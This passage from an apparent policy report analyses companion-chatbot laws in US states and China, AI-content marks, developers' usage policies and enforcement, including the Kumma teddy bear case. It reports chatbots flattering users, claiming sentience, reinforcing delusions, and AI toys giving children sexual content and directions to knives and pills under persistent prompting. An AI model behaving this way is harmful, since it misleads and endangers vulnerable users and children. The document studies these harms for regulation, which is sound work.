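### Reminding lonely users

Companion laws require notices on the assumption that harm arises when users forget, or never knew, that the companion is a machine. Most users chose the app because it offers an AI companion. The teenagers whose Reddit posts Namvarpour and colleagues studied knew they were talking to a machine and still described guilt and grief.

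Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo went further in an opinion paper of February 2026. They argue that regular reminders may be ineffective and could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. This is plausible, since a person with nobody else to talk to might feel more alone and no less attached when told every few hours that the listener isn't real. But the paper doesn't test this in a trial, and they think reminders may help in some contexts. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them.

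A three-hour timer also seems to remind users too late. At one exchange a minute, they would have 180 exchanges before the first reminder, but the chatbots that Cheng and colleagues tested first crossed a safety boundary within ten exchanges on average.

A reminder's wording may matter even more than its timing. In the chat logs of the 19 harmed users, messages often misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. A banner stating that the user is talking to an AI does not contradict this, because a user can believe that the AI is conscious and loves them. Washington's ban on claiming to be human would not stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious. A reminder for these users would have to address such beliefs, and the chatbot would have to avoid reinforcing them in its next message.

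The new state laws give researchers a chance to study how the required reminders affect users. Nine of the laws start in 2027, so a company could compare users in those states with users elsewhere, before and after the reminders begin. It could learn more by randomly varying the wording, within what the laws allow, and recording who stops using the product, who comes back and who seeks help. If companies adopt one national notice for convenience, they will lose the comparison between states and can test only the wording.

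### Marks that feed into ranking

A visible label can reduce only the harm done by each view, and the experiments suggest that this reduction is small for persuasive text. A machine-readable mark can reduce the number of views, because a platform's ranking software can use it to show the item to fewer people. Deezer already limits how widely it shows AI tracks, though it identifies them with its own detector rather than marks.

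Suppose 60% of the AI images that people upload still carry a readable mark, and the platform cuts the reach of marked images by 90%. Views of AI images fall by 54%, even if no viewer would have noticed a label. Most of the remaining views go to people who stripped the marks or used a generator that never added them. The restriction mostly affects honest users, such as a charity that illustrates its posts with AI or someone who relies on it to write in a second language.

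A mark identifying a picture as AI-made is weak evidence of whether the picture does harm, so it works better as one clue among several than as grounds for demotion. If 300 accounts that claim to be unconnected post pictures from one generator on the same afternoon, the marks help to show coordination. A platform could also review an advert before it runs if the advert carries the mark and shows a politician recommending an investment.

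Neither legal system requires this. China makes platforms read the metadata, but only to label the content. In Europe, Article 50 requires generators to add marks and build detectors, but platforms, which control the content's reach, may ignore both. The detectors' shared standard will make them cheap to use from February 2027. The simplest addition would be a duty on large platforms to keep marks intact when they process uploads, because compressing a picture or video can strip its metadata before anyone can read it.

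## Design rules for companion chatbots

Companion-chatbot laws go beyond notices and labels to govern how the product works: whether it may remember a child from one day to the next, whether it may send push notifications, how long a session may last, and what it must do when someone mentions suicide. These are configuration settings, so the laws are the clearest case of regulating a deployment directly. The duties don't depend on training compute, so a start-up that puts a cheap open-weight model behind a cartoon character has most of the same duties as OpenAI.

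American legislators have taken up the idea quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September, and New York added a second, much stricter law in October.

### Which chatbots count

As with the notice duties, most of the 12 state laws cover only chatbots that sustain a relationship, wording aimed at companion apps. The laws of Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, which includes ChatGPT and its rivals.

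Even the narrower wording can cover general assistants. California's definition requires a chatbot to be "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that a chatbot qualifies if it can recall earlier conversations and meet those needs when a user asks it to, even if nobody designed or marketed it for companionship. On this reading, a product's legal status depends partly on memory, because an assistant that remembers nothing between conversations can hardly sustain a relationship.

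New York's new law drops the relationship requirement. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) applies to any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts research and technical tools only if they can't respond on other topics, so nearly every general assistant fails to qualify for the exemption. China's rules exclude whole types of service, such as question-answering and work assistants, unless they provide continuing emotional interaction.

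| Product | California | Colorado, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | New York from 2027 | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| General assistant with memory | Probably covered | Covered | Covered | Mostly excluded |
| General assistant without memory | Doubtful | Covered | Covered | Mostly excluded |
| Tool that answers only coding questions | Not covered | Probably exempt | Exempt | Excluded |

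Under China's approach, rules written for virtual companions do not apply to a homework helper, but people also confide in general assistants, and OpenAI estimates that a small share of ChatGPT's users may be unusually attached to it. The broad American definitions cover those users and also apply the rules to many conversations about routine tasks such as spreadsheets.

Definitions also determine who must comply. Connecticut's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) exempts a company that supplies a model to another business unless the supplier alone decides the use, the interface or the deployment context. A start-up that builds a companion on a developer's API therefore has to comply. This is sensible because the start-up controls the memory, the character and the time limits, but it cannot retrain the model. If the model readily endorses delusions, the start-up can only filter its replies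 or switch to another model.

### Crisis protocols, children and false credentials

All 12 laws require a crisis protocol that detects when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm and refers them to help. According to Tobey and colleagues, states usually make this a condition of offering the chatbot. Several states extend the protocol to violence against others, severe emotional crises or eating disorders. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require an escalation procedure for people who show repeated or severe signs, since a hotline number shown once is easy to scroll past. Connecticut requires a further referral that follows clinical best practice if the user raises the subject again.

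A deployer can meet part of this duty without changing the model, by running separate software that scans the user's messages and displays a hotline number. This doesn't change the model's reply, so California and Connecticut also require operators to take steps against harmful replies. That makes the choice of model part of compliance, because DelusionEval found that models differ widely in how often their replies discourage self-harm.

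Ten of the 12 laws require operators to do more to protect users under 18. The exceptions are Rhode Island's law and New York's first. Operators must typically take reasonable measures to block sexual content, to avoid rewards such as points for time spent, and to stop the chatbot from discouraging a child from confiding in adults. Most must also give parents tools to manage privacy and screen time.

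These duties usually apply only when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor, which gives companies some reason not to investigate users' ages closely. Colorado and Georgia instead require "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating age, though Georgia requires them only where the risk of sexually explicit content justifies them.

Several of the laws also forbid chatbots to pose as licensed mental health professionals, and at least eight other state laws deal only with mental health chatbots. Colorado's list of professions that chatbots may not pose as includes dietitians and lawyers. A regulator can easily test compliance by asking the chatbot whether it has a licence. It is less clear how the rule should apply to a character who calls himself "Doctor" but never mentions a licence.

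### Connecticut and the word "capable"

Lawyers have said Connecticut's law contains a test that is not in it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) reported in May that companies could not offer a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if it was reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" any of eight things, including encouraging self-harm, engaging in romance, and putting validation of the user's beliefs ahead of accuracy. Tobey and colleagues, three lawyers who cite that alert as their own, repeated the description in September and listed Connecticut among the states with a broad definition.

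Both points apparently come from an earlier version of the bill. The act that the governor signed in May has different wording, which matches an amendment published by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The act covers only chatbots that can sustain a relationship, and it contains no "capable of" test.

The abandoned test would have brought capability back into a deployment rule by depending on whether a model could ever show a behaviour. How often the behaviour occurs is more useful to know, because a persistent enough user can get nearly any language model to flatter or flirt. In DelusionEval, Grok 4.20 showed delusional behaviour far more often than GPT-5.4 Mini, but a rule of this kind would treat them alike because both are plainly capable of it. DLA Piper concluded that the test might work as a ban on chatbots for minors. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a similar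 bill, AB 1064, in 2025 because he thought its prohibitions might have that effect.

Compliance with the act as signed depends instead on the operator's effort, so a company can comply without a perfect model. An operator who knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18 must have measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent seven kinds of behaviour. One is manipulative techniques intended to prolong the interaction, such as excessive praise, feigned loneliness when the child tries to leave, or a hint that the relationship depends on a purchase. However, the act names no standard, so the operator of an app that flatters children about as much as its rivals do might argue that it complies.

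### California's two laws

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Governor Newsom signed its successor, SB 1119, on 10 September. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), names it "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents blame ChatGPT for his suicide.

| | SB 243 | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| When child protections apply | The operator knows the user is a minor | The operator must determine age or protect every user |
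| Memory and push notifications | No rule | Off by default |
| Time | Break reminder every three hours | One hour a session and two hours a day by default |
| Restricted behaviour with children | Sexually explicit content | Fourteen kinds, including romance, claims to be sentient and disproportionate flattery |
| Outside checks | Operator publishes its crisis protocol | Risk assessment before release; first independent audit by 2029 |

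Only a parent can change the defaults, and a child without a linked parent account keeps them. Operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent the 14 kinds of behaviour, so a single flattering reply does not break the law. The ban on chatbots claiming to be sentient addresses a belief that users can still hold after a notice tells them they are talking to an AI.

The time limits and the memory rule work together. A one-hour session may still be too long, given how early the chatbots that Cheng and colleagues tested crossed a safety boundary. But if nothing carries over, the next session starts without the accumulated text that makes a model more likely to continue in the same way. However, the law lets operators store conversations for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can choose to continue them. If a 16-year-old reopens yesterday's chat, the model may receive the whole transcript again, and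 the break will have achieved little. The daily limit also applies to each operator separately, so a child can spend two hours on one company's chatbots and then two on another's.

Operators must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot, including any update that materially changes its performance. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic would probably have qualified. Companies with under $500 million in annual revenue need no independent audit until 2032. This spares start-ups a heavy cost, but it also delays audits of the many companion apps made by small companies.

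SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until 1 July. As written, this leaves a six-month gap in which operators have no duty to give California's children break reminders and no specific duty to block sexually explicit content. Careful operators will presumably keep doing both.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to CalMatters, they included a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors, and they let families seek punitive damages. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reported that a coalition of trade associations opposed the bill as overly prescriptive, and that another group said it would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. The Children's Advocacy Institute thought a companion bill in the other chamber did not go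 far enough.

### New York's twelve features

New York's S9051B, signed on 28 October and in force from 1 January, lists 12 "unsafe" features that operators may not provide to minors. Four concern plainly dangerous output: sexual material, promotion of self-harm or drug abuse, encouragement of secrecy or isolation, and engagement that overrides safety guardrails. The other eight cover behavior central to making a chatbot seem like a companion. The chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has feelings, imply a personal relationship with the child, present personal opinions, ask unprompted about the child's emotions, or flatter the child.

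California asks for reasonable measures against flattery out of proportion to the context. New York prohibits a feature that generates flattery or sycophancy "at any point", with no such qualification. No current general assistant could comply with a literal reading of New York's rule. Even the most restrained of the consumer chatbots in the Stanford team's comparison sided with both parties in about one quarrel in four. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, so her definition of flattery will matter a great deal. She can also write regulations, and she would do well to define flattery as a rate measured on a published set of conversations.

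Other provisions may restrict useful products. The law forbids a chatbot from suggesting that it is a human character unless the product can do nothing outside an exempt purpose. A chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln for a history pupil would break this rule if it could also be used for other purposes. Another provision bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or other personal matters that it acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This should reduce chatbots' tendency to agree more with users they remember, and it protects children's privacy.

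The same provision might also forbid useful safeguards such as OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry warning signs about suicide from one conversation to the next. California's memory rule exempts information needed for the child's safety. New York's text has no such exemption, and the attorney general should add one if her powers allow it.

### China's measures

China's rules on human-like interactive services, in force since July, go further than most American laws on children's relationships with chatbots. According to a summary by Latham & Watkins, they completely ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors and require a guardian's consent for children under 14 to use other companion services. Providers must identify minors and move them into a special mode with time limits, though the summary includes no figure like California's one hour. The reminder after every two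 hours of use applies to people who show signs of dependence, whatever their age.

Some of the Chinese duties have few close equivalents in the American laws. A provider may not obstruct a user who wants to leave, and it must stop promptly when asked. It must collect an emergency contact and get in touch with that person or a guardian when a user's life is in danger. California requires an operator to notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line, but it does not require operators to notify adults' families. China also forbids providers to cater excessively to users or induce emotional dependency, even when the users are adults. Providers must file a safety assessment before launch and again at one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and app stores must check that they have done so.

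An American legislator could easily borrow the rule about leaving and the app store check. The rest comes with heavy state control. The same measures ban content that violates "socialist core values", and a provider that must read conversations closely enough to detect dependence can also detect political dissent.

### Lawsuits and enforcement

New York's first companion law was in force by November 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul reminded AI companies of it in an open letter, as WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) reported. The major cases, however, have relied on older, more general laws. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection statutes. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that the states allege ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults. JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE”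 the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* mentions a suit by Kentucky's attorney general, reportedly the first by a state against a companion chatbot company.

Families have also sued. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Adam Raine's parents allege he died because of his conversations with ChatGPT. Hochul was less careful at the signing, where she said that a chatbot had been "actively encouraging" a 16-year-old Californian to end his life, as LaCasse recounts in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Her account came from his mother's letter, not a court's finding.

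Several of the early family lawsuits were against Character.AI, a companion app. In late 2025 it limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then ended such chats for them. Character.AI and Google settled several suits early in 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. A settlement compensates a family but doesn't establish whether the chatbot caused the injury. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and anyone with an unsettled claim may now have to compete with its other creditors, which is a good argument for duties that apply before a product reaches children.

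The new statutes make a case much easier to prove, because it is very hard to show that a chatbot caused a suicide but much easier to establish from a company's own logs that a 14-year-old had memory switched on and talked for three hours. California's public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, without proving injury. If a company deliberately left memory on for 10,000 children, the maximum would be $150 million. Families can sue too, but only for actual harm caused by the violation, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. In Connecticut, only the attorney general can enforce the companion rules. New York's attorney general can also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

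### Vague terms and age checks

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that New York's wording leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The forum's *SB 5 in Five* makes a similar point about Connecticut's act, which does not define "inappropriate emotional dependence". The criticism is fair, but it applies far more to some duties than to others. An inspector can check in minutes whether memory, notifications and time limits are set correctly for a 15-year-old's account. Identifying flattery or dependence takes judgement, and people disagree, as the human graders in the Princeton study did about harmful advice. Heavy penalties for a single lapse therefore suit rules about settings much better than rules about the tone of a reply. Some of these bans will also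 face constitutional challenges over free speech.

Protecting children requires checking everyone's age, including adults'. In California, this should be a light burden for app users. Eichen and Leong explain that operating systems will collect the user's age when someone sets up a device, and apps will receive only an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. A person who opens a chatbot in a web browser may have to submit to a facial age estimate, show identification or use a cryptographic proof, because the state's draft regulations do not accept a user's own statement of their age. New York requires operators to offer at least one method that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and to delete the data immediately.

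Under California's SB 1119, an operator can avoid checking users' ages by giving everyone the children's protections. It would then have to cut adults off after an hour, so few operators of general assistants will choose this. Excluding minors is less burdensome. The operator must still check ages and publish how it does so, but it avoids the child-specific risk assessments, design duties and audits. SB 1119 therefore gives companies a reason to turn children away, although it is meant to make chatbots safer for them.

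### Isolated users, and whom to protect

Keeping lonely people away from companion chatbots can harm them. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, cite studies in which companions supported isolated users, including students who reported that a chatbot had eased their suicidal thoughts. They argue that people who lose a warm chatbot do not gain human company, and may move to open-weight models or role-play sites that nobody supervises. This is plausible, though they give no figures for how many would move. The objection is stronger against a ban than against a time limit, since a lonely 15-year-old in California can still talk to a chatbot for two hours a day if the company accepts her as a user. It hardly applies to a crisis protocol.

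Xu and colleagues criticise two approaches. The first, uniform restriction, removes warmth or sensitive subjects for everyone. They object that harm comes from how a relationship develops over time and seldom from a single phrase, so a cold chatbot available without limit may do as much damage as a warm one. The second protects particular groups, such as minors or the elderly, but no list of groups can be complete. Their example is a 78-year-old with heart failure who lives alone, is grieving for a spouse, and fits three categories with conflicting rules. Someone who loses a job may be at risk without fitting any category. Being labelled fragile can also be humiliating.

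One proposal would regulate "vulnerability situations." A chatbot would respond to signs of vulnerability in the conversation, such as requests to confirm a suspicion or distress when the service is unavailable, and would stop treating the user as vulnerable when the situation ended. The proposal keeps a higher baseline of protection for minors because the main risk to a child, a distorted idea of what relationships are, may never show up in what the child writes.

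The American laws already combine the two ideas to some extent. Every crisis protocol responds to what users say, whatever their age, while most design duties depend on the user's age. This leaves a gap for adults whose trouble does not involve suicide. One man in the Stanford chat logs believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend. In most states, the law would have required only a notice that he was talking to a machine, and a referral if he threatened self-harm or, in some states, violence. Extending the protocols to signs of delusion would help such people more than raising the age limit in the rules on flattery. But software would then have to judge people's mental state from their messages, and it would make mistakes. Because some alarms would be false, an alarm should lead to a gentler reply or an offer of help, never to a locked account or a lasting label.

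### Evidence that the duties work

The evidence that any of these duties reduces injury is indirect. While considering the bills, the California Senate Judiciary Committee conceded that the full effects of people turning to AI in place of human connection "are unknown".

The memory rule has the best support. Several experiments found that stored memories made most models more likely to agree with a user who was wrong, so turning memory off should make replies to children more honest. These experiments measured replies, not children's health. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives a little support to restrictions on chatbots designed to build a relationship with the user, because such chatbots affected users' attachment. The evidence for time limits is that models become less restrained in long conversations, but this doesn't show that stopping a child after an hour leaves them better off.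 Crisis referrals are easy to count, but the count doesn't show who called.

From July 2027, the protections in California's law will end on a user's 18th birthday. Researchers could learn more about their effects by comparing hours of use, expressions of self-harm and crisis referrals in the months just before and after that birthday, since little else about a person changes that week. They would need to allow for parents who had already lifted the limits. The companies will hold the data, and auditors will have to describe how each operator tested its safeguards. But the law keeps the audit reports submitted to the attorney general confidential and gives the public only a high-level summary, so the state would need to arrange access for researchers separately.

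## API terms and usage policies

Laws on companion chatbots place most duties on the company that runs the product, and Connecticut's act exempts most companies that only supply the model. Model developers still have some control, because a start-up that uses a developer's model in its app has to accept the developer's usage policy. The contract makes the start-up responsible for what its product does. The developer monitors the requests that reach its servers and can penalise a customer that breaks the rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, allows the company to warn a customer or to slow, limit, suspend or end its access.

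OpenAI used to check products built on its API before they launched. Its *Usage policies* (2026) lists changes going back to 2021, when the company ruled out tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts and published detailed requirements for each kind of use. By early 2022 it had an "App Review" process. That October it let customers launch without waiting for approval, and on 9 November, three weeks before releasing ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register their applications. From then on it relied on automated and manual monitoring.

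Individual review would have been hard to keep up as the number of customers grew, but dropping it left OpenAI without a list of what customers were building. It still requires approval in a few cases. National security uses already needed it in 2025, and any service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models has needed it since 20 November 2026.

### Four companies' rules

The table compares the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic with Google's general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI and the policy Meta attached to its open-weight Llama 4 models. The date of Anthropic's policy comes from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies. Google's rule on minors comes from its separate developer terms, as quoted in NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*.

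| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 20 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 | December 2024 | April 2025 |
| Political campaigning | No campaign messages at scale | Allowed if not deceptive | No general ban; no deceptive claims about democratic processes | No general ban; no disinformation |
| Impersonation | Banned | Banned, including bots that claim to be human | Banned if undisclosed and meant to deceive | Banned without consent or legal right |
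| Products for minors | Allowed, with limits on content | Allowed, with extra safeguards | Banned | Allowed, with any age checks the law requires |
| Companion chatbots | No specific rule | No specific rule, but no erotic chat | No specific rule, but no pornography | No specific rule |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI | No general duty | Required in every consumer chatbot | No passing off AI content as human work to deceive | No presenting output as human-made |

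The companies differ most on campaigning. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans using its services to mass-produce campaign emails or posts, to choose which voter gets which message, or to run a campaign chatbot that talks to the public. It also bans messages tailored to groups of voters, even if a person reviews each one. Campaigns may still use ChatGPT to draft a speech that a person will deliver, or to analyse polls. Anthropic once banned political content altogether, but Neowin reported in 2025 that the company had switched to narrower rules against deceptive or disruptive uses. A campaign that wanted 10,000 honest emails, each written for one voter, would break OpenAI's rules but probably not Anthropic's, so OpenAI's ban may mostly send such campaigns to other providers.

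OpenAI relies heavily on these rules now that it no longer tracks persuasion as a dangerous capability in its models. In the UK experiments, conversation increased persuasion far more than personal data did, so OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots seems better targeted than its ban on tailored messages.

None of the four policies has a rule about companionship itself. The closest rules are bans on manipulation, such as Anthropic's rule against deceptive techniques that distort behaviour "by impairing decision-making". The policies also set no limit on how long a conversation may last or what a product may remember, although conversation length and stored memories are among the settings that most clearly affect how models behave. A start-up could build a companion that talks to a lonely adult for four hours a night without obviously breaching any of the policies.

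### The teddy bear

The Singapore-based toymaker FoloToy sold a talking teddy bear called Kumma that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested Kumma and three other toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), published on 13 November. Companies marketed such toys for children aged 3 to 12. One of the four discussed adult sexual topics at length and introduced ideas the testers had not raised.

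That toy was Kumma, a teddy bear described in Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*. The sexual conversations came from GPT-4o and took only simple, persistent prompting. But the bear's owner could choose between models, and Kumma was using one from the French company Mistral when it explained where to find knives, pills and matches. OpenAI had no control over those answers.

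OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report came out, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025). Futurism reported that FoloToy stopped selling all its toys and announced a safety audit.

Most AI toys reach their model over the internet, so Kumma's sexual conversations presumably passed through OpenAI's servers, where the company says it runs classifiers (software that flags harmful content) to protect minors. OpenAI has not explained why it acted only after PIRG's report. One possible reason is that a frank answer about sex may break no rule if an adult is asking, and the text alone may not show that the speaker is a young child. OpenAI also could not see the replies from Mistral's model, but it could have learned from FoloToy's website that this customer sold teddy bears.

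A second toy raised doubts about whether OpenAI knew which companies were using its models. The Chinese company Alilo advertises its Smart AI Bunny as using GPT-4o mini, and PIRG recorded the toy discussing sexual kinks. OpenAI told Harding in December 2025 that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain. If Alilo's advertising was accurate, its requests were reaching OpenAI through an intermediary. The new approval rule for intermediaries might make that harder, though OpenAI has not linked the rule to toys.

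FoloToy resumed sales of Kumma, its AI teddy bear, after what it called a full week of review. AFP found the bear on sale again by 28 November, in a story carried by Malay Mail (2025). The toy's model menu now included GPT-5.1, and Landymore inferred from this that OpenAI had "seemingly" restored FoloToy's access. Neither company confirmed it. Coinlive's *AI Teddy Bear Returns After Chatbot Safety Controversy Sparks Alarm* reported that the toy had moved to Coze, a service from TikTok's owner ByteDance, with GPT-5.1 as an option.

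Four months later OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, while FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1. Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, gives three possible explanations. FoloToy's claim may be false, it may have opened an account under another name, or it may be using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. So there is no good evidence that OpenAI ever restored access. Because a toymaker can change its supplier far more easily than its product, FoloToy was out of the shops for about two weeks at most, although the suspension seems to have lasted at least four months.

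PIRG reported in December that the bear no longer explained kinks or how to light a match. That improvement could be due to the newer model, FoloToy's own filters or both. It is unclear whether FoloToy would have acted without the suspension, because the bad publicity alone might have been enough.

The Bunny had not improved enough a year later, when PIRG tested seven toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the Bunny and a stuffed panda from GoLabs gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. Their filters became less reliable as conversations went on, much as chatbots' safeguards do. Eleven months earlier, OpenAI had said it was investigating Alilo.

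### Testing whether developers enforce their terms

PIRG also tested how AI companies screen new customers. In March 2026 it reported signing up for developer access to models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. Only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build and whether it was for minors. The others asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's platforms, taking under 15 minutes on each.

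Anthropic's question therefore did not prevent the outcome it was meant to. One reason, NBC's reporters found, was that Anthropic showed its extra rules on products for minors only to customers who signed up as organisations, not to those who signed up as individuals.

PIRG also found more than 20 toys on sale that claimed to use OpenAI's models and five that claimed to use Google's Gemini. If the Gemini claims are true, those five toys break Google's ban on products for under-18s. Some toymakers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both companies' systems, so their advertising is weak evidence of which models the toys use. An AI developer could find out whether a toy uses its models by buying the toy, talking to it and searching the developer's own logs for the same words.

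These tests show how easily a customer can start, but not how often monitoring later catches such customers, since PIRG's simulated bears never reached any children. Measuring the catch rate would require a test like the one in Riga. An auditor could register 50 accounts, run products that plainly breach the terms, and record how many accounts the developer suspends and how soon.

OpenAI's policy may forbid such an audit, because it bans "unsolicited safety testing". The ban is probably aimed at people looking for ways around safeguards, and the policy allows evaluation and benchmarking. But PIRG's work on Kumma was also unsolicited safety testing, and it led OpenAI to suspend FoloToy. A developer that depends on outsiders to find breaches should clearly exempt those outsiders from the ban, as Abraham and Bucknall's proposed safe harbour would.

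### When the channel owner sets the terms

A shop can remove an AI toy regardless of which model it runs on. In November 2026 the UK government, Amazon and eBay were investigating a toy bunny for toddlers that had given sexualised answers (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*). The bunny was one of at least 28 AI toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. On 3 December Amazon was pulling many AI toys and introducing strict checks for new ones (Ulanoff, 2026, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*). Losing access to Amazon is probably much worse for a toymaker than losing access to OpenAI, because a toymaker can replace a model in days but not a shop of that size.

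Channel owners can also use this power against competitors. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms of the interface that connects businesses to WhatsApp, barring AI providers when AI was the main service on offer, according to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*. A shop could presumably still use a chatbot to answer its customers. After the terms took effect in January 2026, Meta's own assistant was the only general-purpose one left on WhatsApp. The ban depended on the kind of business rather than how the assistants behaved.

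Three small companies, including the maker of the assistant Poke and the French start-up Agentik, complained about Meta's ban on rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp, according to The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). The EU opened an antitrust case in December, after Italy's competition authority had already acted on its own. In March 2026 Meta let rivals back in for a fee, but the EU considered the fee equivalent in practice to the ban. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), published on 9 June, gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms and required it to maintain that access until the case ends. Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of annual turnover if it disobeys.

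This was the second time the Commission had used such an interim order under its current antitrust rules. Meta said it would appeal and called the order "regulatory overreach" at the expense of businesses that pay for WhatsApp (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The decision rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The order can last until June 2029.

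The order complicates any plan to have dominant platforms police chatbots. WhatsApp could have required every assistant to run a crisis protocol, a rule that would be much easier to defend if it applied to Meta's assistant too. But the order restores terms that put no limits on general-purpose assistants, so Meta may hesitate to add any conditions before the case ends.

### Private rules and their limits

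A developer writes its own terms and can change them without outside approval. Anthropic's change on political content allowed some uses the company had previously banned, with no vote or public hearing. Customers usually get notice. OpenAI published its latest changes on 21 October 2026, 30 days before they took effect. A company can also close a gap in its terms, such as the one for intermediaries, in weeks, while a legislature might take years.

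Enforcement is also private. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of FoloToy's suspension and declined to clear up the confusion over GPT-5.1. Customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal only to OpenAI. But private enforcement is faster. OpenAI cut off FoloToy within a day of PIRG's report, while European regulators had still not ruled on Grok's images almost a year after they appeared. Developers could act just as quickly and still publish the number of suspensions, the reasons for them and whether they later restored access.

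Some customers are powerful enough that a developer can't safely enforce its usage policy against them. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026 after the company refused to remove its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Few customers could retaliate this way, but a developer that depends on a handful of large accounts will find it harder to suspend one of them than a small customer such as a toymaker. Both OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to make exceptions for government customers.

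Monitoring conflicts with privacy, most obviously in a toy, where it means that software, and sometimes staff, examine what a small child says at home. US senators who wrote to federal officials in March 2026 were already worried about how much AI toys record, according to Senator Duckworth's office (2026). Some business customers negotiate contracts under which the developer keeps no copy of their requests, which leaves little to review after a complaint. But a developer can ask a new customer who the product is for, and check the answer against the customer's website, without reading any conversations. In Kumma's case, more questions at sign-up would have helped more than more surveillance, provided that somebody acted on the answers.

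### Licences for open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot suspend users' accounts or monitor their requests, so it can restrict use only through the licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4 incorporates the policy in the table, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and obliges anyone whose licence Meta ends for a breach to delete the model. Other licences restrict almost nothing. For example, DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that permits any use.

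To enforce Llama's terms, Meta would have to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and sue. That is feasible against a large company with a public product, whose lawyers will probably read the licence anyway. It is nearly hopeless against an anonymous operator of fake accounts who runs the model on a rented computer. Enforcement therefore depends more on who the user is than on how the terms are worded.

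Many businesses, however, rent open-weight models from hosting companies such as Fireworks instead of running the models themselves. The host has accounts and logs and can suspend customers, so it can enforce its terms even when the model's developer can't enforce its own. A spammer can still move to a host with weaker enforcement, or buy hardware and run the model directly.

### Laws that back the terms

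The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their acceptable use policies for regulators and for companies that build on the models. It exempts many free and open-source models from this requirement, and it does not require developers to enforce their policies.

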